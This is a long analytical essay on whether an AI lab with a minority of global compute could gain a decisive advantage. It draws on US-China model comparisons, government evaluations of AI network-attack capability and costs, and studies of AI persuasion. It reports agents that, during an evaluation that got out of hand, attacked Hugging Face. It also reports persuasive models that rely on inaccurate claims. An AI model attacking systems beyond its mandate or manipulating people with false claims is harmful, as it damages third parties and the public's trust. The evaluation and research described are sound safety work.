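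Evaluations from late 2026 disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and US models is narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that it had shrunk from 15 percent early in the year to 3 percent, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. It compared DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, with an Anthropic model that scored 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the Chinese lag at up to nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

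A gap in percentage points doesn't convert directly into time. When every good model scores above 80 on a test, a small difference in score can hide a large difference on harder work. Caixin Global (2026) reported a similarly small gap of 2.7 percent, from Stanford's AI Index, in the same month that V4 came out eight months behind on CAISI's measure. The November figure has weaknesses of its own, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and the nine months are a journalist's summary of several reports. Still, the estimates expressed in months are fairly consistent:

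| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro on reasoning tests | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro in five domains | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall | about 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, November 2026 | up to 9 months |

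Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. For a decisive advantage, the time the follower will need to match the leader's newest ability matters more, because the leader has that long to use it alone. That time can be much longer than the lag these figures measure if the leader has just made a jump. For example, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though their lag by the backward-looking measure was only about five months. The projection depends on an estimated score for Mythos and on trends continuing, so it could easily be off by several months.

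Release dates also understate the lead. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and the leading labs may have other unreleased models.

### What the headline cost leaves out

The claim that DeepSeek got near the frontier with a few thousand chips is the weakest part of the popular argument that a lab's share of compute doesn't matter much. The $5.6 million figure for V3 covers one successful training run and leaves out staff, data, failed attempts and the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to run. It is about a third of 1 percent of what SemiAnalysis estimates the company and its parent spent on servers. If DeepSeek could have used 50,000 chips at once at the same speed per chip, the run would have taken just over two days.

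Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek needed a large supply of chips to learn how to use fewer. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had that many, and DeepSeek could use them for trial and error. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher quoted by CSIS, thinks the cost of a final run is useful for judging training efficiency but very unhelpful for judging what the model cost.

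Labs should be compared by their total stock of compute, and DeepSeek's is still less than an eighth of OpenAI's. At recent rates of progress, the lag formula predicts a delay of about nine months for a lab with an eighth of the compute. R1 was roughly half a year behind. So DeepSeek did a few months better than its chips alone would predict, a much smaller margin than the $6 million figure suggested.

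### Borrowed models and restricted chips

Distilling other labs' models may account for some of those months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models on a large scale, and Anthropic says Chinese labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. The White House made a similar accusation the day before V4's release. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models.

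Beijing calls the accusations baseless. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributes much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Distillation is also an ordinary technique. DeepSeek made V4 by training specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilling them into one.

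Nobody outside the labs knows how much the copying helped. Scaling01 noticed that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025, even though Chinese labs had less compute, and lists distillation as one possible cause. Another is that labs can train specifically for the index's tests. The index's upper limit might have made American progress look slower, but the pattern remained after Scaling01 corrected for it. Distillation can't account for everything, because American researchers reproduced some of DeepSeek's results. CSIS says American firms had already found some of DeepSeek's methods and kept them to themselves, but others were new.

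DeepSeek may also have had better chips than it admits. SemiAnalysis's count includes 10,000 H100s, which no Chinese company could legally buy. But the analyst Ben Thompson thinks V3 did run on H800s, because many of its engineering tricks make sense only for chips with slow links between them. American officials say DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, a newer Nvidia generation banned in China, for V4. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a set of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that DeepSeek named its training chips in V3's technical report but not in V4's.

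Other firms use American chips without smuggling them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal because US law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips this way in the autumn of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu then postponed its releases because it lacked chips, while American labs made their models harder to distil.

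If Chinese labs fall further behind over the next year, that would be evidence that borrowed compute and borrowed models had been keeping the gap smaller. Anthropic expects that cutting off both could produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months. But the restrictions on each came at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which mattered more.

These allegations, if true, would make DeepSeek's achievement less impressive. But even if every alleged chip is counted, the Chinese labs stayed within a year of the leaders with a small minority of the world's compute.

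### Following is cheaper than leading

A follower has the advantage of knowing that something can be done. OpenAI showed in 2024 that a model could get much better at mathematics and programming by reasoning at length, and DeepSeek followed with R1 a few months later. DeepSeek could skip many of the experiments that a first attempt would need, including tests of ideas that don't work. Scaling01 also mentions this as a likely reason for China's recent speed.

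The compute needed to train a given model also falls over time for every lab. CSIS argues that DeepSeek's efficiency was in line with long-standing trends, and that the surprising part was that it came from China. On CSIS's figure of a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, a lab that reproduces a model seven months later should need little more than half the original compute, even if it is no more skilled than the leader.

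In an interview that Heim and Huang quote, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that DeepSeek needed about twice as much computing power as the leaders to get the same results, and twice as much again because it learned less from the same data. Together, these mean it needed about four times as much. "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips," he added.

This inefficiency adds to the problem of having few chips. A lab with an eighth of the leader's chips and a quarter of its efficiency would have one thirty-second of its effective compute, and the formula would put it about 15 months behind. DeepSeek was much closer than that in January 2025. Liang may have been too pessimistic, or his engineers may have removed much of the handicap with V3. Copying would also have helped, as would concentrating compute on a few runs. Either way, his remark is evidence against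 the idea that scarcity had already made his company the most efficient in the world.

### Whether scarcity helps

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that "scarcity fosters innovation" because engineers who can't get more chips have to find methods that better-supplied competitors never look for. On this view, export controls may have accelerated China's progress, and China will have both good algorithms and plenty of compute once it can make its own advanced chips.

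Scarce compute does seem to have pushed DeepSeek toward efficiency. Its engineers worked around slow links between chips in V3 and went to great lengths to save memory and communication in V4. But American labs, which have far more chips, have worked on efficiency too. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, not far below V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. This suggests that DeepSeek is somewhat ahead on price, though Chris McGuire, a contributor to the CFR piece, suspects that Chinese subsidies keep its prices low.

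A shortage of compute can also hurt a lab in ways that a model's technical report doesn't show. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) draws on Chinese reporting about the 15 months between R1 and V4. DeepSeek was trying to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and in mid-2025 it had a serious training failure. It postponed work on images, partly because it lacked computing power, and lost researchers to richer companies. According to ChinaTalk, the pressure to use Chinese chips probably delayed V4 by months.

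Anthropic argues that better algorithms are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". The "multiplier" part fits what happened after R1, when, according to CSIS, American firms with far more chips began adapting DeepSeek's methods. The claim that algorithms are a function of compute is less certain. DeepSeek found some new methods with a small stock of chips, so discoveries can't simply be proportional to compute. But it began with more chips than nearly any other Chinese company, which fits Anthropic's view that a lab needs a good deal of compute to make such discoveries.

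Heim reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 but thought it wouldn't matter much, because the United States had about ten times as much total compute. He compares chips to factories. A firm with one production line can still build an excellent product, but it can't build many or test many new designs. Export controls therefore affect a single training run least, since even American labs use only a fraction of their compute on one. They affect everything else more, above all the number of copies of a model a country can run.

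The prediction overestimated China, at least on Epoch AI's index, where the gap has never been under four months. The rest of the argument has held up better. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it told customers that a shortage of high-end compute limited how much service it could offer, and that prices would fall once Huawei delivered more chips. DeepSeek could train a good model but couldn't run it for everyone who wanted it. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute for running models. Some of that compute also produces training data for the next model, so a lab that doesn't have enough to run its models may also fall behind in research.

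### Coming first with less

Every Chinese model in these comparisons matched a level that an American lab had already reached. The comparisons show that a lab with a small share of compute can follow roughly four to nine months behind, with help from other labs' discoveries and perhaps their models. To gain a decisive advantage, such a lab would have to reach some important new ability first and keep it from others long enough to use it.

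There is no such case yet among the Chinese labs. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Kimi K3 topped one ranking for building web pages and matched the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Such code speeds up a lab's experiments. But these are narrow leads in fields where several models were already strong. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish their models' parameters, which would give away any advantage within days.

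To overtake a rival that had eight times its compute in early 2025, DeepSeek would have needed methods more than eight times as efficient as the rival's, assuming that both put the same fraction of their chips into training. Liang, however, was describing methods that were four times less efficient.

Every leading lab has only a minority of the world's compute, though, so it is ordinary for a lab to come first with a minority. Scaling01 treats Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the American frontier in April 2026. A few months earlier, Anthropic had between 7 and 10 percent of the world's running compute, and about two thirds as much as OpenAI. By the lag formula, a lab with two thirds of its rival's compute is less than two months behind, and one good idea or a well-timed training run can make up the difference. So a lab doesn't need a dominant share of the world's compute to set the frontier.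 But the Chinese labs, which are several times further behind in compute, haven't managed to set it.

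## Cyber capability: the compute needed to reach it and to use it

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. So a lab without a dominant share of compute was the first to cross a dangerous threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported the result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI has since tested other models on the same attack, in one case together with its American counterpart, CAISI. We can use these tests to estimate what such a model costs to use and to train, and how long Anthropic was the only lab with this ability.

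### What an attack costs to run

AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnets. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The price of an attempt varies widely between models. According to AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so the actual cost of the compute could be higher or lower.

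Ten thousand attempts at $85 each would cost $850,000. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, running OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $30 billion, so the attempts would cost as much as running those chips for about fifteen minutes. A much smaller lab could afford them too, since $850,000 is about 0.05 percent of what SemiAnalysis estimates DeepSeek and its parent spent on servers.

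But all of those attempts would probably have failed, because no model had finished the attack before Mythos Preview. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average, so a low c doesn't help if p is zero. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. But V4 Pro didn't get as far through the network as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even then. V4 Pro's low price is more useful for easier work. On small hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

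Extra inference compute can also raise p. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a similar effect in a separate set of shorter tests, six of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. Limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets. An actor with spare chips can therefore get more out of the same model, although Opus 4.6 used the full 100 million tokens on The Last Ones and still completed only half of the steps on average.

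A harder test gives a better idea of the price of a successful attack. In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The attacker has to gain administrative control of the research network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the simulation took five months to design, build and secure. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that it had done best of all the models on The Last Ones in July.

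The argument for thresholds predicts this kind of jump, from no successes to nothing but successes. The successes were also cheap, at a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 each, 10,000 successful attacks on similar networks would cost about $1.7 million.

An actor that wanted to surprise all its targets on the same day would need far more chips than one that attacked them over several months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost about $11 an hour, enough to rent five or six H100s at $2 an hour each. If OpenAI's prices at least cover its computing costs, 10,000 simultaneous attacks would need no more than about 55,000 H100s. That's 3 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but slightly more than the 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis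 counted for DeepSeek and its parent company. So even simultaneous attacks wouldn't require anything close to a dominant share of compute.

### What it costs to train the attacker

Training takes much more compute than an attack, and leading American labs publish few details about it. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 allows a rough estimate of the training compute needed, because it later completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model uses 104 billion parameters for each token.

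Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did V4 Pro. At six operations per active parameter per token, the main run would take

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit rate does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about two months for the run. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost just under $30 million, enough to pay for more than 300,000 attempts at $85 each. This is only an order-of-magnitude figure, and it leaves out the experiments behind the run, any failed runs, and the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through long tasks, which may have been expensive.

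Even if the real cost were ten times higher, several dozen companies and governments could probably pay it. By the end of 2025, 100,000 H100s would have been less than 1 percent of the world's running compute. So training a model that can sometimes take over a weakly defended network doesn't require a dominant share of compute, though doing it before anyone else would cost more.

### How long the first lab was alone

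GPT-5.5 reached the threshold soon after Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and just over three weeks later AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while AISI's post of May reports three of ten. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on some of the smaller hacking tasks.

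Those three weeks are a poor measure of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic had its model in-house for six weeks before the announcement, but OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. A lab could also extend its lead by improving a finished model. By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview that completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The first version had failed Cooling Tower, an attack on industrial control systems, but the later version completed it in three of ten attempts.

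| Model | Released or announced | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | tested by May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Open-weight models take longer to catch up. AISI's July study compared two of them with older closed models on 70 small tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was closer to seven months behind. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six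 to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

The network results are weaker evidence than the small tasks, because AISI has built few such networks. On Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This lag roughly confirms AISI's range but gives less reason to think the gap is still shrinking.

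A lag this long means a moderate difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a bit more than half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, so the difference is probably larger now.

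The lag is shorter than one would expect from chip counts. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lab four to seven months behind has between a fifth and two fifths of the leader's effective compute. Moonshot's and Zhipu's chip counts are almost certainly a smaller fraction of OpenAI's. Copying and skilled engineering seem to have made up part of the difference in both hacking and general ability.

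### Why Kimi K3 fell short

Kimi K3 was the first open model to complete The Last Ones, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The open-weight lag was therefore only a little over three months, measured by the first complete attack. But Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to more than 40 percent.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found a much larger gap on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model must build a working attack from each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The worst outcome for the victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and K3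 for none. On The Last Ones, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and K3 averaged 17. The best two American models finished in six and seven of ten attempts.

K3 did make partial progress on the browser vulnerabilities. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 separate abilities, beginning with reaching the vulnerable code, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 scored 32 percent, better than GLM-5.2's 24 percent but well below the American average of 76 percent. Most of that progress, though, would be of very little use to a real attacker.

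A shortage of training data about hacking could explain the result. The US government accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and the public versions of those models block advanced requests for help with attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 could have learned general knowledge and programming from Claude's answers without learning to write exploits, because those answers would rarely have included exploits. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, so they measured abilities that would have been hard to copy through distillation.

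A shortage of compute could also explain it. Models learn to carry out long operations by practising, and a practice attack of 100 million tokens uses 40 times as much compute as one of 2.5 million, so a lab with few chips can run fewer long attempts. Irregular's own tests fit this explanation. K3 did well on self-contained problems, including browser exploitation and memory corruption, and became the first open model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. But in research on real software, it never turned a promising lead into a confirmed vulnerability. Irregular concludes that K3 trails the best closed models more in keeping a long operation on track than in knowledge of security.

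K3's result on The Last Ones may not need a special explanation. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The blogger scaling01 estimated a general lag of similar length. Other Chinese models aren't consistently worse at hacking than at other things either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged slightly less in hacking than it did overall, and that V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.4 mini on hard hacking challenges and scored only a little above it overall. If missing data were the main problem, we'd expect all these models to have an obvious weakness in hacking.

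The missing-data explanation is more convincing for exploit writing, where K3 failed completely. A follower could also do more about a lack of data than a lack of compute. Vulnerability reports and hacking exercises are widely available, so Moonshot could build its own training material without acquiring many more chips. If compute is the main constraint, K3's successors should keep trailing in long operations until Chinese labs have more compute. The two causes probably overlap, because generating good practice material also takes compute.

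If blocked answers do slow followers down, the leading lab can extend its lead in hacking without any additional chips, by refusing to sell that ability while still selling everything else the model does.

### Attacking networks that fight back

A decisive advantage would require breaking into the networks that rivals guard most carefully, and none of these tests covers such a network. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize the attacker for setting off alarms. Defenders could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If they had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, an attacker who could otherwise complete every step would succeed only 19 percent of the time. If the chance at each step were 10 percent, the attacker would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

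Zero Energy is more realistic but still has no security team watching it. Help Net Security lists several other limitations. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the machines lacked patches released since September 2026. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though without login details. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations use cloud services.

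On the other hand, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the models found routes through the network that nobody had planted for them. They formed hypotheses about the network's protections, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because larger budgets, better supporting software or help from a human expert could improve their performance.

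The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a position between these. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks. But he doesn't consider the result evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. That seems fair, and it means the models remain largely untested against the military and intelligence networks that matter most for a decisive advantage.

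An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about large-scale attacks outside the laboratory. During a security evaluation that got out of hand, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. One full attempt on The Last Ones costs $85, so at that rate 700 agents would cost about $60,000, which even a small lab could afford. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face needed considerable effort and the help of open-weight models to fight off the attack. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI tools. A hospital or a water company would probably have done worse, and a military network might have done better.

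Recent attacks on governments also fall well short of a decisive advantage. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, all of which are still operating.

### Patches and the short life of a secret

A lab that discovers thousands of vulnerabilities can use them for attack or defence. Anthropic chose defence with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software before others exploited them. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar, small-scale effort at AISI, whose engineers used leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform.

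This works only if defenders finish before followers catch up. AISI describes the open-weight lag as the time defenders have to prepare. That isn't long for a large organisation. The NCSC now advises patching within hours rather than days, and expects open models with hacking skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's in 2027. Systems too old to patch will stay vulnerable until their owners take them offline.

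A leader intent on domination would instead keep the flaws it discovered secret. Even rivals with most of the world's chips couldn't fix them until they had a model good enough to find them. This is the best case for a decisive advantage with a minority of compute, but the leader would have very little time to act. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within weeks, and a rival with a comparable model can search its own systems for the same flaws.

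Secret vulnerabilities also lose their value through use. Each attack leaves traces that defenders can use to work out what happened, and once the software's maker releases a patch, the flaw is useful only against people who haven't installed it. An attack on 10,000 networks at once would expose the attacker's methods almost immediately. Using a flaw against a few targets keeps it secret for longer, but a few targets aren't enough to overpower all rivals combined. An attacker could get around some of this by quietly breaking in early, installing hidden access that survives later patches, and activating it everywhere on the same day. That would be hard to do with a lead of only a few weeks, because the preparation takes time.

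AI may also find new flaws faster than people can fix the old ones. In November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI had made it possible to exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, though it hadn't invented new ways to attack (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). He considered China the actor best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. China has a small share of the world's compute, so at least among Britain's adversaries, other strengths such as experienced staff and existing access seem to matter more than compute. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

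A large share of compute probably helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one route into a network, while a defender has to check all the code it depends on and monitor every machine continuously. If both sides had equally good models, the side with more chips could check more code and monitor more machines. An actor with a minority of the compute therefore has its best chance to attack before its rivals have a comparable model, when their extra chips help them least.

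### Systems that no network reaches

Militaries and power companies keep their most sensitive systems disconnected from outside networks, a practice known as air-gapping. AISI's simulations all begin with the attacker already on the network, so they don't test how a model would cross an air gap. The model would need someone to carry malware in or to tamper with equipment before it was delivered. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached the computers at Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB sticks. That operation took a long time, targeted a single site, and required good intelligence about the equipment there.

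Better models would make parts of such an operation easier, like writing the worm or understanding the machinery. Mythos Preview's later success on Cooling Tower suggests that industrial systems aren't especially hard for AI once it has access. But recruiting insiders and intercepting deliveries take people and time, which extra inference compute can't replace.

To have a decisive strategic advantage, an actor must be able to survive retaliation. An attacker might shut down a rival's banks, ports and power grid in a day and still face missiles controlled by an isolated command system. To prevent retaliation, it would have to disable nearly all of the rival's forces at once, without a rehearsal, and do the same to every other rival that might respond. A hacking lead could contribute to a decisive advantage in other ways, such as by letting an actor steal a competitor's models or take over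 its chips. On its own, a lead as long as those seen so far looks like enough to do enormous damage but probably not to gain lasting control.

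## Persuasion: whether scale or training method matters more

An attacker who can't reach an isolated missile system through a network might still persuade someone who works there to help. An AI system that persuaded people far better than any human could also win its owner allies, votes and obedience, perhaps without breaking into anything. Conversation takes little compute, so the owner might not need many chips to run it. But if persuasive ability comes mainly from scale, the labs with the largest training runs will have the best persuaders. If it comes mainly from training methods, a lab with few chips could match or even surpass them.

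### Scale and training compared

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested both explanations on 76,977 British adults. Each person chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the largest, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, took tens of thousands of times as much compute to train.

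People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model's effect is the average final rating of the people it tried to persuade, minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Across the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 2.1. The researchers also gave a set of open models identical training in ordinary conversation, so that little except scale differed between them, and found a gain of 1.8 points. They found no reliable gain from scale among commercial models, which developers train in different ways.

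Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, made a bigger difference than scale. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points. On the trend for all models, gaining 3.5 points from scale would take about 160 times as much training compute.

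Hackenburg and colleagues then tried training models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations barely helped. A reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, worked better. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had taken about 50 times as much compute to train.

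| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Models told to use facts and evidence were more persuasive than those told to use storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy in the study. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

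The extra claims were also less reliable. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

False claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A large Llama model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models eventually run out of solid facts and produce weaker claims.

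### What a lab with few chips gives up

Based on the trend across all models, a lab with an eighth of its rival's training compute would have a persuasive effect about 1.4 points smaller than the rival's, and a lab with a hundredth would have one about 3.2 points smaller. Either lab could probably make up much of the difference with better training and instructions. The rival could use the same methods, but the reward model helped commercial models much less than open ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing between them to matter.

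The results also show no sign of a threshold at which persuasion suddenly improves, as hacking did on Zero Energy. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, a straight line described the gains from scale about as well as a curve did. A lab with few chips could therefore keep up in persuasion, but it would have trouble opening a large lead.

The small Llama model's result depended partly on a larger model. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. An actor copying the method would need a capable model to do the scoring, although today's open-weight models should be good enough. It would also need conversations with real people. At about £12 an hour, the rate the group paid participants in a later study, that many nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, a sum few serious actors would find prohibitive.

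Better training doesn't necessarily favour small actors, however. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a powerful lab could keep its best methods to itself and use them to shape public opinion. The newer GPT-4o shows how much an undisclosed change in training can add to a model's persuasiveness.

Other evidence that small models persuade well is weaker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed two models with 32 billion parameters among its top performers, but the "voter" they had to persuade was another AI model.

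### Against debating champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled people, with 6,923 participants. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each participant was randomly matched with a model or a human persuader and wasn't told which. In three of the experiments, each pair discussed one of ten British policy positions, for a median of 14 minutes.

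The human persuaders were skilled and had incentives to try hard. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the positions, and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The top persuaders in each group won up to £1,000.

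| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for human persuaders.

Coaching didn't close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three debaters came back to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they did about one point better than before, which could have been chance. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI average.

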